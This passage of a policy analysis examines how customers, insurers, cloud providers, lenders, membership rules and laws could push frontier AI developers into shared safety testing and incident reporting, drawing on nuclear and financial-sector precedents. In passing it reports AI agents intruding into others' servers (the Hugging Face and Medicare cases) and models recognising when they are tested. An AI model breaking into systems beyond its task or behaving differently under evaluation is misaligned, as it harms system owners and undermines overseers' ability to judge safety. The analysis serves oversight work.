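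The statement may still have had some effect. Amodei signed it, and his September essay used the same phrase. Outlook India reports that when Altman endorsed the essay, he said pacing had been a major subject of discussion inside OpenAI in recent weeks. Those discussions could equally have been about the Hugging Face attack. Employees would have more influence over a particular scheme if they asked for something specific, such as the right to speak privately to outside evaluators, which METR proposed the day before Anthropic's announcement.

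### Public comparison

Small developers can make a large developer's absence more visible by publishing results from the same tests. Having no published results is much more awkward for a company when eight competitors have published theirs than when most have published nothing.

The forum post *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* uses Euro NCAP as a precedent. Euro NCAP has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Testing is voluntary, but carmakers take part because good ratings are valuable to them. Euro NCAP can also buy a car and test it without the maker's cooperation, so a carmaker cannot avoid a bad rating by refusing to take part. An AI evaluator could similarly test released models without the developer's cooperation, but not internal ones.

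Researchers can also compare companies by what they disclose. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* scores the company on individual questions, such as how it obtains its training data, and cites the document that supports each score. Researchers don't need access to a company to do this, so no company can opt out. But the scores reward a company for describing its practices, even poor ones.

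Incident counts would be a particularly bad basis for ranking developers, because the developer with the most users will usually have the most incidents, and the one that looks hardest for them will find the most. A better ranking would compare whether each company reports incidents, how quickly it does so, and what access it gives evaluators. There is still little evidence that buyers of AI choose suppliers on this basis, and customers can apply pressure more easily through contracts.

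### The fear that safety rules protect the leaders

In Katz and Shapiro's model, small firms want to connect with larger rivals, but some small AI developers are suspicious of schemes that larger rivals propose. According to Infocom, a Greek trade publication, Aidan Gomez of Cohere argued that the leading laboratories' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else.

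This suspicion is reasonable, since the fixed costs of testing weigh more heavily on a small company. Exempting small companies may not solve the problem. Some provisions of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more, and Amodei cites both laws as examples of how to spare smaller developers. But Lawfare reports that startups dispute whether these thresholds free them from higher compliance costs. One plausible explanation is that large customers and investors ask small suppliers to meet the same standard anyway.

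The complaint is weaker against limits on the pace of development. A limit that applied only to the most capable models would hold back the leaders first and give Cohere time to catch up. It would protect their lead only if it also slowed the companies behind them, or if the leaders could decide when it applied.

A reporting scheme that small developers design themselves largely avoids Gomez's objection, because they set the rules before any large developer joins. They could keep the reports short, charge fees in proportion to revenue, and require most small members to agree to any later change. The agreement requirement might deter a large developer that wants more influence, so the founders would have to decide how much control to give up in return for its incident reports. They also need to address suspicions like Gomez's before they start, because in the invented example the scheme can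 fail if just two of the eight small developers stay away.

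## Making participation a condition of contracts, insurance and computing

Small developers seldom have enough influence to bring a large developer into a scheme. The large developer's customers, insurers, lenders, investors and computing suppliers may have more, because each provides something it wants. Any of them can refuse to deal with a developer that stays outside a scheme, without waiting for a new law. Making participation a condition of doing business raises the expected penalty for staying out, whereas members-only benefits reward joining.

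A condition works only if the developer needs what the outsider would withhold, cannot get it elsewhere, and believes that the outsider would really withhold it. For example, a company that supplies half of a developer's computing could do great damage by cutting it off, but the developer can safely ignore the threat if it knows the supplier can't afford to lose the income.

### What a threat to leave is worth

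The effect of a buyers' threat depends on how likely the developer thinks they are to carry it out, as the running example shows (all its numbers are invented). With legal protections in place, joining the full scheme leaves the large developer $25 million a year worse off. Suppose buyers of $500 million of its services announce that they will buy only from members. The developer's profit margin is 20%, so losing them would cost it $100 million a year. But it sees only a 20% chance that they would leave, so the expected penalty for not joining is $20 million a year. Joining would still leave it $5 million a year worse off than staying out, so it refuses.

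| Chance that buyers leave (invented figures, $ million a year) | Expected penalty | Net gain with legal protections | Net gain without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | −25 | −80 |
| 20% | 20 | −5 | −60 |
| 25% | 25 | 0 | −55 |
| 80% | 80 | +55 | 0 |

With the legal protections, the developer breaks even on participating once it sees a 25% chance of losing the buyers if it refuses. Without the protections, that chance would have to be 80%, and few groups of customers could make such a threat believable. Legal protection and pressure from buyers therefore work much better together than separately.

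The developer may also find new customers. If it could replace half of the lost sales, the expected penalty would fall to 10 and its net gain to −15. Buyers can make the threat more believable by writing the condition into their contracts with a date and testing a member's model as a replacement beforehand. This is difficult if the only members are small developers with weaker models.

### Government contracts

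The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, proposed a clause in June 2026 that goes some way towards such a condition. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, explain that it would apply when a large language model processes government data. Its main terms on safety and reporting are:

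- The contractor must pass the relevant duties on to the model's developer, even if the developer has no contract with the government, or get a written assurance that the developer meets them.
- It must tell the government within 72 hours if it learns that anyone in the supply chain has broken the clause.
- It must give notice within seven days of finding a change that materially weakens the model's safeguards.
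- The government may run its own automated tests of safety, bias and truthfulness, and need not reveal how they work.
- It may suspend use of a model that performs badly, and can end the contract over some breaches.

Under these terms, developers would give the government test results and warnings, but they would not have to share anything with other developers. The GSA could add that obligation by requiring developers to be active members of a recognised scheme. The requirement would have to cover developers' internal models, such as the one in the Medicare case, as well as the models the government buys.

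A procurement rule is more believable than a private buyer's threat because officials have to apply it to every supplier. It may still be weak if the developer sells mostly to businesses, or if an agency wants a particular model badly enough to grant an exception. Companies can also lobby to change the wording. The GSA revised its March draft after industry pushback that Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes as substantial. The June version exempts models embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors, and lets developers withhold trade secrets and model weights.

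Governments also use their buying power for purposes other than safety. The same clause would prohibit a model from refusing government work based on its supplier's discretionary policies, which some developers might regard as safeguards.

### Large business customers

Anthropic earned nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, roughly $1.1 billion out of nearly $4.6 billion, from two customers who had no long-term contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Either customer could have asked Anthropic to join a shared testing and reporting scheme and expected it to consider the request seriously.

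But such leverage can disappear quickly. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. If the two customers had kept spending at their 2025 rate, they would have accounted for less than 4% of that revenue. Their spending probably grew too, but a customer is still wise to ask for such terms early.

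Most businesses would find it hard to carry out a threat to leave a developer that hasn't joined the scheme. A company that has built a product on one model would have to retest it on another, and the best alternative may come from a developer that is also outside the scheme. Smaller customers usually have to accept the developer's standard terms.

A less drastic approach is to ask developers for information. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety and reporting obligations. Ben Colman, who runs the deepfake-detection company Reality Defender, told Bloomberg Government that if corporate users have to disclose incidents, their suppliers have more reason to fix problems beforehand. A bank that has to explain a failure to its regulator needs the facts from the developer, so it benefits directly from prompt reports.

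Many buyers could adopt the same standard clause, so that none has to negotiate alone. They should be careful about agreeing to boycott non-members, because that could expose them to an antitrust claim.

### Liability insurers

So far, insurers have mostly responded to AI by excluding it from coverage. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office drafts standard policy wording, issued optional exclusions for generative AI with an edition date of January 2026, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. The product-liability version, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes coverage for bodily injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from discussing such exclusions to using them.

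A blanket exclusion gives AI developers no reason to join a scheme, because joining does not restore cover. An insurer could instead restore cover for businesses whose AI supplier is a member. Those businesses need liability insurance and often cannot bear a large loss, so they would have a reason to press the developer to join. Econofact notes that insurers lack reliable data on AI incidents from which to predict losses, so they would also benefit from the data a reporting scheme collects.

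Insurers have much less direct influence over the largest developers, because a developer that already carries most of its own risk loses little when an insurer refuses to cover the rest. In October 2025, Insurance Journal relayed a newspaper report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Another source put the figure significantly lower, but all agreed it fell far short of the potential losses from multibillion-dollar claims. Kevin Kalinich of Aon, OpenAI's insurance broker, said insurers broadly lacked the capacity to cover model developers. OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money, possibly in a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures.

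Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for part of the damage, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's inspections, pricing and conditions outweigh that effect. For frontier AI, he favours a specialised insurer for catastrophic losses, ideally a mutual owned by the developers it covers. He concedes that such an insurer is unlikely to appear without a legal mandate. He would bar captive insurers that cover only their owner, because they let a company avoid outside scrutiny. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although it did not fund the research.

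### Cloud providers

Developers need huge amounts of computing to train and run frontier models, so a supplier's refusal to provide it would hurt them more than almost anything else. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. It has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI over terms that run into 2029. Few other companies could replace that much capacity at short notice.

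The threat is hard to believe, however. Once all the capacity is available, SpaceXAI would lose about $3.1 billion a month in income by cutting Anthropic off. A provider usually cannot add a condition partway through a multi-year contract. Amazon and Google also own part of Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, so withholding computing from these developers would reduce the value of their own investments.

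Several providers also compete with their customers. Anthropic warned in its filing for a stock-market listing that the major cloud companies might favour their own models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. If SpaceXAI could cut off Anthropic's computing on safety grounds, Anthropic would reasonably suspect a commercial motive. Any such condition should therefore let an independent body decide who counts as a member, and require the provider's own AI business to join too. A developer such as Google, which runs its own data centres, would escape the condition.

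A condition on new capacity would be more believable. A provider could put members first in the queue when it opens a data centre, which would cost it little if demand exceeds supply. The prospect of a few months' delay might persuade a developer to join if it is racing to train its next model.

### Investors and lenders

Anthropic filed publicly for its stock-market listing on 26 October 2026 and devoted 93 of the filing's 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In an earlier version, which Wang and Soni (2026) reviewed for *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, the company conceded that its models may recognise when it is testing them, which significantly limits its ability to judge their safety.

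These disclosures help investors price the risk, but they do not require Anthropic to do anything about it. Anthropic also told investors that new models drive its revenue and that the returns on its safety spending are unclear, so shareholders may even push for a quick release over a long outside test.

Shareholders also have limited power to insist on participation. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders will largely control the company through a special class of shares. He also calculates that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Once a company is listed, a shareholder who sells in protest takes no money out of it, because another investor buys the shares.

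Investors have the most influence before they hand over money, and Anthropic will probably need to raise more, since Mowshowitz puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Lenders are better able than shareholders to keep a company in a shared testing and reporting scheme, because a loan agreement can require the borrower to stay in it. Lenders are unlikely to demand full repayment from a financially healthy borrower that leaves, but they could credibly threaten to charge it a higher interest rate.

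### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

The best-documented case of an insurance condition tied to a safety scheme comes from the American nuclear industry. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to the government's. That December, the electricity companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

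The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry. Those who joined for a single inspection could not come from the company under review. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks on site, then wrote and reviewed its report. INPO passed useful lessons to other plants without naming the inspected site.

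INPO graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president privately revealed all the grades to the 26 chief executives together, and anyone whose site had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The public did not see the grades, but INPO told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, about serious problems at particular plants.

The insurance link came through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the plant owners' mutual, which covers an owner's own losses, such as property damage, decontamination and interruptions to power. NEIL charges less for sites with good INPO grades and requires its members to belong to INPO or show that they have arranged equivalent oversight. By 2011, no member had left INPO, and the National Commission was told that NEIL's board would quickly discuss withdrawing cover from any that did.

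This condition meets all parts of the test fairly well. A shutdown or an accident can cost a nuclear operator far more than it wants to bear alone, and few insurers offer such cover. The threat to withdraw cover is believable because NEIL's members share one another's losses. If they kept insuring a company that had rejected inspections, they would be paying for its carelessness.

### Peach Bottom

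Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, shows what this arrangement could do and how slowly it worked. In November 1984, the plant's operator, Philadelphia Electric, told INPO to send NEIL every evaluation of its reactors, because NEIL had made that a condition of insurance. Zack Pate, INPO's president, described the arrangement in a January 1988 letter to Philadelphia Electric's board, and the company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

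Pate's letter sets out what followed:

- **December 1984:** INPO's inspectors find clear evidence of declining performance.
- **December 1985:** they return early and give the plant a 5, the lowest grade.
- **October 1986:** the grade improves slightly, to 4.
- **31 March 1987:** the NRC orders the plant to shut down after reports that operators had slept on duty.
- **September 1987:** INPO finds many of the same problems and gives the plant another 5.
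- **December 1987:** Philadelphia Electric at first refuses to show INPO its internal investigation, then lets one INPO manager read it.

The investigation material included claims that everyone in the control room had once been asleep. Pate told the board that senior management was at fault and that the company had scapegoated the operators. He asked the board to send his letter to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC.

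Austin told the NRC that the letter raised "no new substantive issues". According to TMIA, an anti-nuclear campaign group, he resigned on 3 February, five days after forwarding the letter. The National Commission says that several executives lost their jobs because of INPO's criticism and that the case taught the industry to take INPO seriously.

The insurance condition deserves less of the credit. Peach Bottom kept running for more than a year after its first rating of 5, and Pate's chronology does not mention any action by NEIL in that time. The National Commission attributes the shutdown to INPO's concerns, but Pate attributes the order to the reports of sleeping operators. Six General Electric engineers, hired by the utility to make the control room more professional, had reported the behaviour to the NRC after complaining to management without success. Even after the shutdown, the NRC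 found that getting a full response took "considerable prodding" from the NRC and other outside organisations.

INPO's supporters put more weight on peer pressure than on money. Claims Journal (2010) attributed its success to the involvement of chief executives and to tough but private reviews by colleagues, rather than to costly penalties. NEIL could still have played a useful role, since its insurance condition gave every operator a reason to stay in INPO, where private meetings put pressure on those whose plants did badly.

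Safety and reliability improved. In World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* (2010), INPO's chief executive reported that output had risen from about 63% of the maximum in the 1980s to about 91%, while workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen by a factor of six. Nobody can say how much of this was due to INPO, because the NRC regulated the same plants throughout.

### What AI shares with nuclear power and what it lacks

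Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies, little expertise outside them and a shared reputation. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and new regulation that would hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The same worry led the electricity companies to create the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

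But a nuclear plant needs a government licence, and the NRC could close Peach Bottom when INPO's warnings were not enough. American developers do not need a licence to train or run a frontier model. Electricity companies also had less to fear from showing one another their plants, since most served separate areas and used similar technology. An inspector lent by a rival AI developer might learn something worth billions, so AI schemes would do better to employ permanent inspectors and borrow experts only from organisations that do not build models.

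AI also has no equivalent of NEIL. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), drew attention to NEIL's membership rule. A mutual for AI could begin by covering income a developer loses when it has to withdraw a model, which is the kind of loss NEIL covers. That would make it cheaper for members to act on bad test results and give them a reason to inspect one another before agreeing to share losses. It would need deductibles so that careless developers still paid part of the cost. However, the richest developers might see no need for it, and smaller members may be unable to cover losses as large as OpenAI's or Google's.

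The timing of a condition also matters. Every American electricity company with a nuclear plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but new reactor companies are hesitating to join. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that only one of the nine companies in a government pilot programme had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Many new developers are years from producing electricity, so they may not yet need the insurance that would give them a reason to join. An AI developer can likewise do dangerous work before it has customers or liability cover to lose. It still needs money and computing at that stage, so investors and cloud providers are the outsiders best placed to make participation a condition.

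## Deciding who may join and what only members receive

A scheme's membership rules determine how much a company loses by staying out, and investors and cloud providers that want a developer to join depend on those rules. An organiser has to decide who may join, what each member pays, what it must contribute before it receives anything, what outsiders get, and how a member loses its place. Companies have little reason to join if outsiders get most of what members do, but withholding too much can deny outsiders warnings that would protect the public.

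### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus examined why countries that agree about climate change cooperate so little to address it. A country pays the full cost of cutting its emissions but shares the benefit with every other country, including those that do nothing. An AI developer that files incident reports is in a similar position.

A simplified model with invented numbers shows the difficulty. All countries in it are identical. Each gains 1 from every unit of emissions that any country cuts, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2. A country acting alone cuts 1 unit, because any further cut would cost it more than it gained from that cut. Members of a coalition take one another's gains into account, so each cuts 3 units in a coalition of three and 4 units in a coalition of four.

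If one of four members leaves, its costs fall from 8 to 0.5, which saves it 7.5. It cuts 3 fewer units and the other three members each cut 1 fewer, so it loses benefits worth 6. Leaving therefore makes it 1.5 better off. In a coalition of three, the saving and the loss are both 4, so nobody gains by leaving. No coalition larger than three lasts, however many countries there are.

The penalty on outsiders has to be larger when a coalition requires more of its members. A penalty of 1.5 would hold four members together, but holding ten together would take 31.5, because each of them would have to cut 10 units.

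Nordhaus tested this idea in a model of the world economy with 15 regions. Members of his climate club commit to a minimum price on carbon dioxide, which he varied from $12.50 to $100 a tonne. They also charge a tariff of up to 10% on all imports from outsiders. Without a tariff, the only stable coalitions barely cut emissions. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in most regions, but at $100 even a 10% tariff fell far short of doing so. The results assume that outsiders do not retaliate, and Nordhaus proposes changing trade law to prevent it.

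Unlike a climate agreement, a safety scheme cannot charge tariffs, but it can reserve some benefits for members. A tariff penalizes outsiders without raising their emissions, whereas withholding safety information from a developer can make its models more dangerous. The best benefits to reserve are therefore ones that outsiders want but that the public can safely do without.

### Entry criteria and fees

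The financial sector's Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC) is a useful precedent. Banks, insurers and other financial companies use it to warn one another about cyberattacks and fraud. FS-ISAC vets every applicant, and its *Operating Rules* limit full membership to regulated financial firms and their trade associations. Companies that sell security products or run security for banks join on separate terms. A regulator's staff can access the members' channels only if they are authorised and need the information for purposes such as protecting the regulator's own systems.

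An AI scheme could similarly admit any company that builds capable models, can keep other members' secrets and agrees to report its incidents. The planned Standards Authority would use a high capability threshold to decide which models need testing. That makes sense for testing, but such a threshold would be a poor entry rule because it would keep out a company a year away from building a frontier model, when joining would be easiest for it.

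FS-ISAC bases its annual dues on a firm's exposure to cyber risk, using measures such as assets and revenue. Members fall into nine tiers, and those that pay more receive more. In 2025, a firm in the lowest tier received one login to the service that carries alerts, while firms in the highest tier had unlimited logins. Only the top four tiers could attend the monthly meeting of security chiefs, and only the top five were eligible for the committees that set the sector's threat level.

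The health sector's centre, Health-ISAC, gives members in every fee tier the same benefits. Its 2024 fees ran from $2,400 a year for organisations with revenue below $100 million to $95,000 for those with $100 billion or more. The largest members paid about 40 times as much as the smallest, although their revenue was at least 1,000 times as high.

Giving all members equal benefits, as Health-ISAC does, would suit AI better than reserving committees for the biggest payers. Small developers already suspect the leading ones of writing rules for their own advantage, and reserved committees would confirm that suspicion. Fees at this level would hardly affect a large developer's decision to join, because it has far more to lose from disclosure.

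### What a member must give before it receives

The simplest defence against free-riding is to withhold reports from members that file none. The Frontier Model Forum describes information sharing as typically "bidirectional", with all parties contributing and benefiting. A strict rule would make contributing a condition of membership.

The rule has a serious flaw, because withholding a warning from a company that broke the rule may harm people who have nothing to do with that company. Suppose members learn that agents on routine research tasks have started breaking into servers. If the scheme doesn't warn a developer that has filed no reports, that developer's agents may break into a hospital's server next.

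Strict reciprocity also treats a careful company with no incidents as a free rider, and it encourages others to file trivial reports to keep their access. A better rule would require each member to report what it finds or, every three months, sign a statement that it searched its logs and found nothing reportable. A false statement would be a clear breach, whereas a lack of reports by itself proves very little.

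FS-ISAC uses a milder form of reciprocity. Sharing is voluntary, but a member that wants a seat on a regional threat committee needs subject expertise and a record of sharing. Public information counts as a submission only if the member can connect it to an event at its own firm. An AI scheme could copy both rules, which reward useful contributions while still keeping members that share little informed.

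### What outsiders get

FS-ISAC gives each piece of information one of four labels, known as the Traffic Light Protocol, to control how widely it can be shared. The right-hand column shows how an AI scheme might use the labels.

| Label | Who may receive the information | Possible use in an AI scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the recipients the source names | An attack that works on one member's unreleased model |
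| Amber | Members' staff who need it, and contractors bound to secrecy | A jailbreak that works on several models and has no fix yet |
| Green | Peers and trusted partners too, but not through public channels | Signs that an AI agent is probing a server |
| White | Anyone | A fault that developers have fixed, and a test for it |

At FS-ISAC, the company that supplies information chooses its label, and unlabeled information counts as amber. FS-ISAC does not name the source of an alert unless the source agrees. A firm that leaves must still respect the labels on the information it received.

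These rules protect the source well, but they also let it withhold a warning from people in danger. An AI scheme could let its neutral staff remove the details that identify the source and then overrule a red or amber label when an outsider faces serious harm. They would need a short deadline, perhaps 72 hours. Developers would accept this more readily if the scheme released only what people need to protect themselves.

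FS-ISAC lets American community banks and credit unions with less than $1 billion in assets choose to receive only the alerts that are critical to the sector, without using the members' platforms. An AI scheme could adapt this by offering urgent alerts free to every developer, including those that refuse to join.

The running example, whose figures are all invented, can be used to estimate the cost of this generosity. With legal protections and a 20% chance of losing buyers if it refuses, the large developer would be $5 million a year worse off by joining. Now suppose the scheme builds shared test suites that are worth $10 million a year to the developer and open only to members, and that urgent alerts account for half of the $20 million in value the developer gets from what it learns from other members.

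| Invented figures, $ million a year | Learning only members get | Test suites | Expected penalty avoided | Costs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test suites | 20 | 0 | 20 | 45 | −5 |
| Test suites for members only | 20 | 10 | 20 | 45 | +5 |
| Urgent alerts also go to everyone | 10 | 10 | 20 | 45 | −5 |

The test suites make joining worthwhile, but free alerts undo this because a developer gets them whether or not it joins. Protecting outsiders therefore reduces the incentive to join by $10 million a year, which the scheme has to make up elsewhere. A 30% chance of losing buyers would be enough, raising the expected penalty for staying out to $30 million and returning the net gain from joining to $5 million.

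Free alerts also weaken a scheme that has only the eight small developers. If alerts make up half of what each developer learns, the information that only members receive is worth just 3.5 a year to each, against costs of 6. The test suites would have to be worth at least 2.5 a year to each developer to cover the rest.

Test suites are a good benefit to reserve for members, because developers could train on them if they were public. Withholding them does put the public at some risk, since outsiders' models may get weaker tests. But an outsider can write or buy other tests, whereas it cannot easily find out about an incident at a rival developer.

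### Suspending a member

Some members will join for the benefits and report nothing. In the invented example, when alerts are free and the chance of losing buyers is 30%, an honest large developer gains 5 a year. If it joined but filed no reports, it would avoid its disclosure cost of 25 and gain 30.

Cutting the developer off from other members' non-urgent reports would reduce its gain from dishonesty to 20. Taking away the test suites as well would reduce it to 10, still twice what the developer gains by being honest. The remaining advantage comes from buyers, who still think the developer is a member in good standing. Honesty becomes the better choice only if the scheme suspends the developer publicly, so that it loses as many customers as an outsider would.

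Smaller members may hesitate to suspend a company that supplies most of the reports. In the example, each of them receives 12 reports a year from the large developer. They lose nothing by suspending it if it has stopped reporting, but they could lose a lot if it still reports, only late or incompletely. Lighter penalties suit those cases better, such as losing a vote or a committee seat until the member catches up.

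Under FS-ISAC's rules, the board reviews any breach of its antitrust guidelines and can end the offending firm's membership without refunding the rest of its annual fee. An AI scheme could use a similar penalty for members that hide incidents, but people who do not work for competitors should make the decision. They should give the member written reasons and a chance to reply, and state what it must do to return. The scheme should keep sending urgent alerts to a suspended member and accepting its reports.

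### Proposals for an AI equivalent

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an information-sharing centre for AI security, or AI-ISAC. The Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber director would set it up, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the government's cybersecurity agency, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and still did not know when the centre would be ready, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In November, President Trump's AI task force was still discussing national standards for how developers report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

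IT-ISAC, the IT industry's information-sharing centre, would rather extend existing centres, as the title of its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* suggests. It would clearly benefit from that choice, but existing centres do already have members, staff and confidentiality rules. They are less prepared for reports that a member's own model has misbehaved, since they mostly handle attacks by outsiders.

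Demand for a body of this kind is strong. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields ranked information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness among priorities for AI security. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argued for an AI "threat fusion center".

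The US government has already created a narrower body, Gold Eagle, which collects reports of software flaws that AI models discover. AI developers take part voluntarily. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle sends confirmed flaws to software vendors, system operators and government agencies so that they can fix them faster. Free urgent alerts follow the same principle of sending information to whoever can act on it. But Gold Eagle deals with flaws in software, so it would not collect most reports of a model's own misconduct.

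The most detailed proposal for AI incidents is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which the Open Secure AI Alliance published as a draft in August 2026. Nvidia announced the alliance just after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit for open-source software, now runs it. Members of SAFE would have to report any case in which an AI system enters someone else's system without permission, even if the developer thought the system was a simulation. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists the main deadlines:

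- **As soon as possible:** tell the affected organisation.
- **Within four business days:** send SAFE a confidential report.
- **Within 30 days:** publish a preliminary account, where appropriate.
- **Within 90 days:** explain what the company has done to fix the problem.

The Medicare intrusion would clearly have qualified. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August. If the reporting period began then, a confidential report would have been due by 18 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia 23 days after that.

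SAFE would treat open and proprietary systems alike and prevent any single company from controlling its findings, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). It might also publish reusable tests, which would help outsiders, but SAFE could then no longer offer members exclusive access to those tests, one of the best rewards for joining.

The alliance has more than 100 members, including Microsoft, Cisco and Hugging Face. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI were not among them in October, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, pointed to the hundreds of companies waiting for approval, but those software companies cannot report incidents that happen inside the four absent frontier laboratories. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been very little pushback against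 the draft. That is more plausible for current members than for the four laboratories, which have the most to disclose and are offered no formal legal protection by SAFE in return for disclosure.

### How far antitrust law allows exclusion

A scheme that makes membership valuable also has to be careful about whom it turns away. The Sherman Act covers agreements among competitors to shut out a rival, and two Supreme Court decisions define much of what competitors may do. The antitrust agencies now offer less help because, as Felstead notes, they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024.

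The Associated Press (AP) was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that barred its members from selling news to outsiders. A newspaper that did not compete with a member could join fairly easily, but a competitor had to make a large payment and win a majority vote of the members, unless the member it competed with waived these conditions. In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the US Supreme Court held that these rules broke antitrust law, even though newspapers could buy news from other agencies. AP could still choose its members, as long as it ignored whether an applicant would compete with existing ones.

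*Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985) gives organisers more freedom. A purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers had expelled a member without an explanation or a hearing. The former member could still buy from the cooperative but lost its share of the profits. The Court held that such an expulsion is not automatically illegal. To have it treated that way, the challenger must first show that the cooperative has market power or exclusive access to something companies need to compete. Otherwise the rule of reason applies, even if the member had no hearing.

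If three developers of closed models set up a testing scheme and voted on whether to admit a company that releases open models, the vote would look uncomfortably like the AP case, especially if the newcomer's free models would take their customers. It would be safer to have independent staff apply published criteria without considering competition. The Linux Foundation's vetting of applicants to Nvidia's alliance is closer to this approach, if the foundation applies clear criteria.

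A rule that sounds neutral can also exclude every open-model developer. For example, a duty to withdraw a model after an incident would do this. The duty has a real safety purpose, but an excluded developer could argue that stricter testing before release would achieve the same thing. The scheme would have a better defence if its organisers had seriously considered this alternative.

Small developers are more likely to be kept out by membership requirements than by a vote. A high flat fee or a minimum number of reports a year could exclude them just as effectively, and either would be hard to justify on safety grounds. The group can avoid this by charging fees that rise with revenue and letting members state that they have nothing to report.

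The legal risk of excluding a company grows as membership becomes more valuable. If a scheme offers only some useful tests, an excluded company can compete without them, and the scheme has considerable freedom under *Northwest* to exclude it. If governments, insurers and large customers all require membership, the company may be unable to sell its models without it. A court could then treat membership as essential to competition and judge the exclusion much more harshly.

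AP's ban on selling news to outsiders also shows the risk of stopping members from sharing their own safety findings. A scheme can reasonably forbid members to pass on another company's confidential report, as FS-ISAC does, but it should leave them free to warn anyone about their own incidents.

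## Requiring participation by law

A large developer can ignore its customers, its insurers and a scheme's membership rules if it accepts the consequences, but it has less choice about obeying a law. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that place safety duties on frontier model developers and require them to report some incidents to a public authority. None of these laws requires developers to test one another's models or tell one another about incidents.

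The EU, California and New York identify the models they cover mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. The last two rows of the table are proposals.

| | Who it covers | Incidents to report, and how fast | Outside testing or audit | Maximum penalty and start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Serious incidents, without undue delay (the Act) or within 2 to 15 days (the code) | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions; the Commission can also test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
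| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | None required | $1 million per violation; since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | The same incidents, within 72 hours | None required | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations; from January 2027 |
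| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | The same incidents | Annual independent compliance audit | Audits start in 2028 |
| Australia's plan (not yet law) | "Frontier AI" companies operating there, not yet defined | Incidents, not yet defined, "rapidly" | Independent evaluation | "Significant penalties", with no figure or start date |
| US federal bills (not yet law) | Varies by bill | Incident reports in some | Audits or tests before release in some | None in force |

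Anyone who has to comply in Illinois should take the reporting deadline and the penalties from SB 315 itself.

### Testing and sharing under the laws in force

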